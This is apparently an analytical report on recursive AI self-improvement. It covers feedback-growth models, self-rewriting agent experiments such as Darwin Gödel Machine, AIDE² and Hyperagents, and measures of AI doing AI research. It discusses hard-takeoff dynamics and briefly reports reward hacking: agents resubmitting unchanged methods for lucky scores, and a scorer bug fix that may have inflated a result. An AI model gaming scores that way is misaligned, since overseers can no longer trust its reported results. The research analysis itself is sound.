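People still do much of AI research, so the assumption that L = C·A doesn't fit today's laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also covers partial automation. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. This requires each gain in ability to increase research effort by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next gain.

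They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. By their figures, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so steady progress has needed effort to grow as fast as efficiency. A 15% gain in efficiency adds about one point to the index. A model that is one point better must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%, or the laboratory will need more people or computers to keep up the pace. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

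To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from the time of 3.7 Sonnet found no clear benefit to engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

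This calculation is easy to push in either direction. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain in effort per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 9% | 15% |
| Uplift is twofold, not fourfold | 4% | 15% |
| Labour is only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| All of the fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three | 9% | 7% |

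Each of these changes has some support. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's *Notes* summarise researcher Thomas Kwa's argument that the uplift for individual Anthropic researchers is probably above twofold, because the company reported that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so in their framework faster staff would add much less to total effort than the fourfold figure suggests. The tenfold yearly gain in efficiency comes from an estimate that covers the whole process of building a model, not just the main training run.

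The loops are probably still below the threshold. The correction for labour's share is the best founded, because staff who work four times as fast still have to wait for experiments. With that correction, the loops are well below the threshold even if it is 7%. But the gain per point is an average over a period when AI tools went from almost useless to very useful, so the latest point is surely worth more than the earlier ones. In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note about the paper of the same name, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

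A loop could also pass the threshold and then fall below it again. Suppose that two parts of training each use half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. The whole process can then become at most twice as efficient, however efficient that part becomes, just as research speed can only double while people still do half of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

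*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, since AI so far seems to reach mainly the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. If that continues, each new model will bring a quick run of improvements and then a pause.

### Reproduction numbers

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a number for AI research that plays the same role as k in Fermi's reactor. It equals the amount by which a gain in ability raises research productivity, times the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles if the number is above 1, but its effects die away if the number is below 1.

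In the simple equation, where AI does all of the research, this number is λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues' condition has the same threshold. Burtsev adds a delay for each development cycle. This helps separate questions that people often confuse, namely whether the feedback amplifies itself, how fast it does so, and how fast progress is already going.

In his basic model, more researchers or more money speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory can therefore move very fast while its feedback is fading. The reproduction number can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, since the amplification starts from zero and rises smoothly. However much research the laboratory does, a gain can't grow by a factor of more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a cycle of six months, a gain can grow by at most 44% in a year.

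Burtsev ran scenarios with a cycle of six months. Without feedback, his hypothetical AI field takes 24 years to reach human-level AI and another 72 to reach superintelligence. Moderate feedback, with a reproduction number that rises a little above 1 for a while, cuts these times to about 13 years and another 12. Very strong feedback cuts them to four and a half years and less than six months. He chose the feedback strengths to show different outcomes rather than estimating them from data, so these dates aren't forecasts. But the scenarios show that feedback can greatly shorten the time from human-level AI to superintelligence even when it barely changes the date of human-level AI. Even if the reproduction number never reaches 1, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback.

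The model also bears on the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether one project would pull ahead. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain the feedback alone, but together they can, because the combined number is 1.1. If AI companies learn this much from one another, the whole field could accelerate before any single company could do so in secret.

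### Where insight enters the equations

None of these models includes a moment when an AI comes to understand AI theory. Burtsev's threshold doesn't depend on reaching a particular level of ability. In these models, an AI's insight would affect research speed only by changing one of the quantities in the equations, and the effect depends on which one.

A theory that helped researchers pick better ideas would raise δ, the productivity of each researcher. Research speed would jump at once, but the feedback would grow or fade just as it did before. In the fading example, where λ − β is −0.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, doubling δ would cut that time to six months. Each later doubling would take longer than the one before. After about 40 months, software would be 32 times as efficient and its doubling time would be back to 12 months.

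A theory that opened up a new area of research could instead lower β, so that the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly. Suppose that in the same example λ − β rises from −0.2 to 0.2 and δ stays the same. The next doubling takes 10.4 months instead of 12, a difference hardly anyone would notice. After 40 months, software is 32 times as efficient, the same gain as with the higher δ. But research is now twice as fast as at the start and still speeding up, whereas with the higher δ it has slowed to its starting speed.

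A breakthrough can have a similar effect in Burtsev's model, where progress gets harder as a field approaches the limit of its current methods. If researchers are halfway to that limit and a discovery doubles its distance from the starting point, the room left for improvement triples, and so does the reproduction number. It could rise immediately from 0.6 to 1.8, although the acceleration would build up over several development cycles.

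Insight could also shorten the loop. An AI that understood its weights well enough to rewrite them could skip some training runs. If each trip around the loop brought a 50% gain, a thousandfold improvement would take eight and a half years with six-month trips, but only four months with weekly ones. This is the most direct route to a hard takeoff, but only if there is another 50% to find every week, and quick loops have so far run out of improvements soonest. Shortening the loop once also can't produce an asymptote, because the loop would have to keep getting shorter.

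A theory that made small experiments more reliable would also help. If an AI could learn from an experiment a thousandth of full size what people learn from one a hundredth of full size, the same computers could run ten times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case, where extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments, this may be the only way for software alone to keep the feedback going. The AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments, since a one-time improvement would again speed up research without changing whether the feedback grows or fades.

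Research can speed up suddenly even if the feedback fades. A theory that made ideas succeed twenty times as often would raise δ twentyfold if nothing else held research back. Even in the fading example, software would then become a thousand times as efficient in about a year instead of twenty. To produce the sudden, self-sustaining change that Yudkowsky forecast, a single insight would have to either greatly raise δ or greatly shorten the loop, and also make λ greater than β if it wasn't already.

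## What happened when programs were allowed to rewrite themselves?

Programs have been able to edit parts of their own code for more than forty years, and some became much better at their tasks by doing so. But the feedback in the growth equations continues only if a rewritten program is also better at producing the next improvement. A chess program that speeds up its own search will play better chess but will be no better at finding the next speed-up.

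When a program gets better at improving code, this is called second-order improvement. A fair test would give the original program and the rewritten one the same code to improve and the same budget, then compare the results. Few researchers have run this test. Most have plotted the best score so far, which rises in any search that keeps its best result, even if the program doing the searching never changes.

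### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

Around 1980, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look at the extreme cases of anything interesting". His earlier program, AM, had discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code. Short mathematical programs often still mean something after a small change, but heuristics took much more code, and small changes mostly turned them into nonsense. So in EURISKO Lenat split each heuristic into many small labelled parts and stored heuristics in the same form as everything else, which let a heuristic edit other heuristics or itself.

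In 1981 Lenat won a national tournament of the war game Traveller with an unusual fleet of small, slow ships designed by EURISKO. He won again the next year under changed rules. EURISKO evaluated its designs by simulating battles, but after every twelve hours or so of computing, Lenat also went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

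EURISKO's edits to itself gradually stopped leading to further useful edits. Lenat concluded that the program had too little knowledge of the world to tell a promising change from a silly one, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. In 2008, Yudkowsky instead thought that EURISKO had access to its own heuristics but no insight into them, so the access helped it little. Hanson agreed with Lenat, arguing that AIs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. Today's language models have much of the broad knowledge that Lenat wanted, so letting them edit programs partly tests his explanation.

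In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, described a program that would rewrite itself using proofs instead of trial and error. It starts with an ordinary method for doing its job, a proof searcher, and axioms describing its hardware, its starting code, its surroundings, and the goal it should maximise. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites, along with attempted proofs that switching to the new code now would achieve more than leaving the code alone. When it finds a valid proof, the program makes the switch, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

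A program that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A valid proof must therefore show that rewriting now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber could prove that each rewrite would be the best one available, given the axioms and the goal.

This would be the strongest form of insight, because the program would have proof that a change was worth making before trying it. But a Gödel machine can't make any change that it can't prove is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements, so the machine could never make some good rewrites, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss any rewrite whose proof took too long to find.

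Requiring a proof that a change will help rules out nearly everything people do to improve AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training, and a tool designed for one set-up can confuse an agent in another. Nobody has axioms that predict how a network with billions of weights will react. Later systems went back to making changes and measuring the results.

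### Language models that edit scaffolds

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by the average result it achieved when improving solutions to a sample problem, which was to work out a hidden rule about ten-digit binary strings from examples, some of them mislabeled.

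With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the language model, average performance rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use well-known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate the best solutions so far. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improver got worse. An improver that GPT-4 produced in four rounds also beat the original on five new kinds of problem. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to places.

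The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the same idea to a whole coding agent. Zhang and colleagues began with a simple agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, their software picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The agent read the records of its own test results, proposed a new feature, and added it to its own code. The software then tested the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it did well. Any agent that could still edit code went into the archive, even if it was worse than its parent. This mattered because two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents.

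The first agent solved 20% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, and the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included viewing a file a few lines at a time and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started from a very basic agent, so much of the gain came from adding features like those human engineers already build into coding agents. The best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but commercial agents still scored higher.

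### Editing the software that trains the model

Changes to a scaffold don't alter the model inside it, but AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has worked on the programs that train its own models. A person marks the lines of code that may change and writes another program to score the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Two versions of Google's Gemini model propose edits, the scoring program grades them, and the system builds on the good ones. It needs thousands of samples from the models.

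One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, that multiplies tables of numbers when Google trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up the multiplications that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the method experts had designed. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of that time, the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

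If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, or triples every year, a 1% saving is worth three or four days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Savings this small would barely improve the next Gemini's ability to run AlphaEvolve. The saving in human time may matter more, since the kernel work took days instead of months. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design the company's next AI chips.

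AlphaEvolve can help produce new model weights, because Google can train the next Gemini with the software that AlphaEvolve made faster. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with a better model, so the new Gemini could improve AlphaEvolve in turn. But each round includes a full training run, and people choose what to optimise.

### Eight days of AIDE²

The company Weco AI announced AIDE² on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), and published a full account in September. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of agent. An inner agent tries to improve pieces of code, such as a program that trains a small model, within a fixed budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent. The system keeps a rewrite if the new inner agent's solutions score higher on data the inner agent can't see.

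In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of the inner agent, and the system kept seven. The inner agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749, so about three-fifths of the gain only brought the inner agent up to the level of an existing design.

The outer agent, which did the rewriting, was Weco's commercial agent, itself the product of the two years of human work. It stayed the same throughout the run while it improved a simpler program of similar design, and the improved program never took over the editing. It would therefore be misleading to say that eight days of self-improvement beat two years of human work.

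The number of improvements isn't strong evidence that each one made the next easier to find. In a list of 100 random numbers, an entry beats everything before it about four times on average, not counting the first. Weco's run had seven such records, and two further runs of the same experiment had four and two. The three runs averaged 4.3, about what independent attempts would produce.

But the final agent really was better. It matched or beat the commercial agent on four sets of tests that weren't used to choose the rewrites. One was on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The first agent nearly always tried to improve its best solution so far, while the final agent split its effort among five strategies and regularly tried a different one on the best solution. The final agent also read short summaries instead of the full history of its attempts, which made a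 typical request to the model 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the tests.

### Does a better program make a better improver?

Zelikman and colleagues warned in 2023 that a program can be better at improving solutions to ordinary problems without being better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, accounts for this possibility. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that it guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a good choice if its descendants do well.

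"Darwin Gödel Machine" indirectly tested whether better coding agents are also better at editing coding agents. It compared a version of the experiment in which each new agent could edit itself to produce offspring with one in which the original agent did all the editing. Scores rose in both at first, but the gains soon tapered off in the second. Better coding agents therefore seem to have been better editors, which makes sense because editing an agent is a coding task.

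That explanation wouldn't apply to an agent that reviews scientific papers, since a better reviewer isn't necessarily a better programmer. In a follow-up paper, *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the program that does a task and the program that improves it into a single piece of code, and let the improver rewrite both. They ran it for 100 rounds on two jobs at once: predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper, and designing the rewards used to train a simulated robot. The table shows median scores on new tasks.

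| | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0 | 0.060 |
| After 100 rounds with a fixed improver | 0 | 0.213 |
| After 100 rounds with an improver that could rewrite itself | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| After 100 rounds of a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Changing the improver clearly helped. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the system at least matched what people achieved by adapting the older method by hand.

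Zhang and colleagues then measured second-order improvement directly. They gave improvers from the earlier runs 50 rounds to produce a program that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task the improvers hadn't worked on before. Each improver stayed fixed during the test, so any gain had to come from what it could already do. The original improver usually achieved nothing, and improvers from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved almost nothing. The improvers that had been free to rewrite themselves achieved a large gain. In a further experiment, the researchers traced nearly all of this gain to the improver rather than to the task-solving code that came with it.

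This is the best evidence so far that a program can become better at improving programs. But the first grading program scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so an improver that had learned to check formats could gain a great deal from one repair. The improver also acquired a lasting memory and a record of which versions had done well. These are useful, but an improver can gain a memory only once. To show that the feedback sustains itself, researchers would have to compare several generations of improver and find that the gains don't shrink. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

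Weco also ran a direct test, called the ignition test. Srikanth and colleagues took the inner agent from the 47th round and made it the outer agent, with a copy of itself to improve. For comparison, they gave the same copy to the commercial agent that had produced it. Each outer agent had three runs of 50 rounds. The average final score was 0.780 with the new agent as the outer agent and 0.782 with the commercial one. The new agent approached its final score in about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the commercial agent, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

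The original run had also ended at 0.778, so three sets of rounds with two different outer agents finished with almost the same score. Perhaps 0.78 is close to the best any scaffold can do on these tasks with this model. If so, even a much better improver couldn't have finished far ahead, and the number of rounds it needed to get there would be a more useful measure than its final score. The test might have given a clearer answer if it had started from a weaker agent.

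*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey from the end of September 2026 that is not yet peer-reviewed, finds that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings. It concludes that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

### Why the gains stayed bounded

All the scaffold experiments kept the language model fixed, so a better scaffold could only bring out abilities the model already had. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold still solved only about 19% of SWE-bench tasks, while the best evolved scaffold went from 50% to 59.5%. The evolved scaffold could use a better model, but it couldn't produce one. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training program too, but they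 left this for later work because training is so expensive.

Smaller improvements also take more testing to detect. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks and a rewrite might raise that to 60%. Telling the two versions apart with reasonable confidence takes about 200 tasks for each. If the rewrite adds only two percentage points, it takes about 5,000. Fewer are enough if both versions attempt the same tasks. Each time the gain halves, the number of tasks needed quadruples, so a search could slow down even if good ideas were no harder to think of. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

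Test scores can also be misleading. AIDE² always builds on its highest-scoring agent, so a lucky score can send all later rounds in a poor direction. One of its scoring programs had a bug that failed every test case if any one failed. The final agent included a small fix for this, which may have raised its score on that task without making it better at research. Any system that selects programs by score encourages reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the job better. Automatic scoring also works only for tasks a computer can check, so AlphaEvolve can't take on work that needs experiments done by hand.

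Some gains didn't carry over to new tasks. The agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, less than five points above the starting agent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run did transfer well, scoring 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved there. But the original Darwin Gödel Machine, with its instructions for improving coding agents, had a median score of zero on both paper decisions and robot rewards. AIDE²'s gains carried over better, though its agent from round 47 beat its final agent on two of the four outside tests. The last two accepted rewrites had improved the score that the system was selecting for but made the agent worse on those two tests.

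### What this means for the 2008 claim

These systems already have the short generation time that a hard takeoff needs. AIDE² tried a new rewrite about every two hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine averaged one every four hours. Neither took off, because the gains were too small and didn't clearly lead to larger ones. Running the same loops faster would mostly get them to the same plateau sooner.

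These results fit both Yudkowsky's view that a self-improving AI needs more than the ability to rewrite its own source code and Hanson's view that most bursts of self-improvement end quickly. The experiments can't show who is right, because Yudkowsky predicted a jump for an AI that understood AI theory, and none of these systems came close to understanding it.

A language model can, however, read a record of failures and suggest a sensible remedy, which EURISKO could hardly do. This supports Lenat's belief that broad knowledge would make self-editing more productive. But the results don't look like the work of a program that understood its own design. The final AIDE² agent included a new rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. The rule lowered the scores of suspicious solutions but never changed the ranking, so it had no effect on which solution the agent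 chose. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which of the agent's other parts matter.

The result most favourable to Yudkowsky is from 2023, when self-editing helped GPT-4 and harmed two weaker models. This suggests a threshold of ability below which rewriting one's own scaffold does more harm than good. The experiment covered only three models and one kind of problem, but Fan and colleagues similarly found that only their largest model could usefully edit its own weights. In both experiments, the models above the threshold made useful but limited gains.

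## How much of AI research can AI systems do?

In the experiments with self-rewriting programs, people chose the score that the programs tried to raise. An AI researcher also has to choose what to measure and work out what a disappointing result means. Yudkowsky's threshold was an AI that can do AI theory the way human researchers try to do it, so today's systems should be judged by how much of the whole job they can do.

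OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases, using a scheme from Epoch AI. Researchers decide what to work on, design an idea, build the code and data, run the experiment, analyse the results, and communicate them to colleagues. Then they decide what to do next. AI systems have become very good at building the code and data and running experiments, but are much weaker at deciding what to work on.

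### Writing code and running experiments

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree.

Claude also fixes problems in the computer systems used for research. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Fewer researchers now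 come, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

Anthropic gives every new model the same small research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

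This is good evidence that newer models are better at this kind of work, because the task stayed the same. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. Anthropic says in a footnote that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The code behind a leading model leaves much less room, since engineers have already spent years on it. When AlphaEvolve improved a kernel that Google's experts had designed, it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

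### Inventing a method for a fixed goal

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents had to both invent and code a method for training a strong AI model whose only teacher is a weaker one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

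The agents designed every experiment themselves, but they had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents similar work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent described its proposed training method in writing before seeing any results, then trained a small model for about half an hour and posted the score for the other agents to read. The agents couldn't see the test questions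 or copy answers from a stronger model.

The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved results on all of them. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the researchers had kept hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on larger models, in one case 4.7 times the size.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it and try again. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human idea.

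This result shows less about the quality of the ideas than it seems to. The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault, while the researchers supplied about four for each, or 30 in total. If the AI and human ideas were equally good and only luck decided which scored highest, the best of the 154 ideas for a fault would come from the agents 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven faults about 83% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

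The number of attempts is an advantage, though. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour, so a laboratory can easily buy 150 attempts from agents. The agents also don't seem to need people to choose their direction. They did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own ideas as in 30 further runs where they started from a human idea.

Chen and colleagues found that some of the agents tried reward hacking, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better result by chance.

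In an early trial, an AI model helped to train one slightly more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct all ten faults in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65% on a test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet could only supply examples, not change the training method, so the trial only partly resembles an AI building its successor. The training was also meant to improve Opus's behaviour, whereas the feedback in the growth equations requires successors that are better at research.

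### Two questions without a score

Answers to open-ended research questions can't be scored automatically. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave AI agents the main questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' own authors, who had already spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' answers as if they were reviewing them for a conference.

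For one question, the agent had to find out whether researchers can split a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. For the other, it had to design an alarm for a family of neural networks that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These networks lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they have. The alarm had to go off when accuracy falls, but not in response to harmless changes in the data.

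Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for using AI models, and further credit for experiments. It could search the web, hand work to other agents, and send its drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The table shows the original authors' scores.

| | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
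| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did well at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the scaffold. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' opening hypotheses were also good, and the original authors said these resembled their own early ideas.

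The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the network's inner workings could beat ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agents had mostly tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, which were too weak to show whether the ideas were good.

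The agents also had plenty of warning. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer built into their scaffold never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, an author of the personas paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

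Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they produced some minor findings that interested the original authors.

### How much can two cases show?

Two rejections are weak statistical evidence. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, both papers in a two-question study would still be rejected a quarter of the time. Even with a success rate of 78%, both would be rejected about one time in twenty. The reviews are more informative than the number of rejections, because both papers were far from acceptable and had similar faults.

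Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the question about tables of data with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's scaffold. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding and using a real dataset, but its experiments were again too weak, and it contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. So the failures don't seem to come from one model or one scaffold.

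The graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers also say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They published the reviews so that others could check their judgement, and they also published most of the material from the runs. The study has no human comparison. A good researcher new to the question might not have produced an acceptable paper in six days either, and the original authors took months.

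The results are for AI models from mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones, including Claude Opus 5. Some of the failures look fairly easy to fix. An agent that loses track of time or forgets the page limit needs better reminders, and the agents' literature reviews improved a lot when the researchers let the model reason for longer. The agents' poor judgement about when to abandon an idea looks more serious, because they could check their remaining time and budget whenever they liked and their reviewers kept telling them that the work wasn't good enough.

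### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement directly. Its researchers took real sessions in which a person and Claude had investigated a problem together, and picked 129 moments when the person went in an unhelpful direction. They showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the person had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64%.

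The test favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a mistake. When it ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. In real work, nobody knows in advance whether the person is about to make a mistake. A model that wins 64% of comparisons at the bad moments and 20% at the good ones would beat the person more than half the time only if people went wrong at more than two thirds of all moments. The improvement from 51% to 64% is progress, but it doesn't show that Claude would direct a project better than a researcher does.

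OpenAI's records show a similar gap in how researchers use agents. Its agents' output grew in every category of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. This measure probably understates how much agents help with planning, since it counts words, and a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than a training program. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

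### The companies' own measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's work in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | With AL4, more than 90% |
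| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys the solution | None |

The share of work that Claude leads was under 1% in February. It was only 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, so nearly all of the increase came in five months.

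A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, both copies probably make the same mistake. Work records are also likely to miss some of people's thinking, since a researcher can reject a bad idea without writing anything down.

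A measure like this can also rise much faster than the ability it is meant to track. Suppose Claude did 45% of the work on every task in February and 55% in August. The share of tasks in which it did more than half the work would go from zero to 100%, although its contribution grew by only ten percentage points. A jump from 1% to 26% in five months is therefore not good evidence of a jump in ability.

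The definition of "leads" matters even more for Yudkowsky's claim. At that level, Claude starts from a prompt written by a person, so somebody has already decided what the problem is. Under this definition, Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research and development without choosing any of the problems it works on.

The index improves on Anthropic's earlier evidence, which included a survey of how its staff used its models. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing, and the lack of detail in its questions. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

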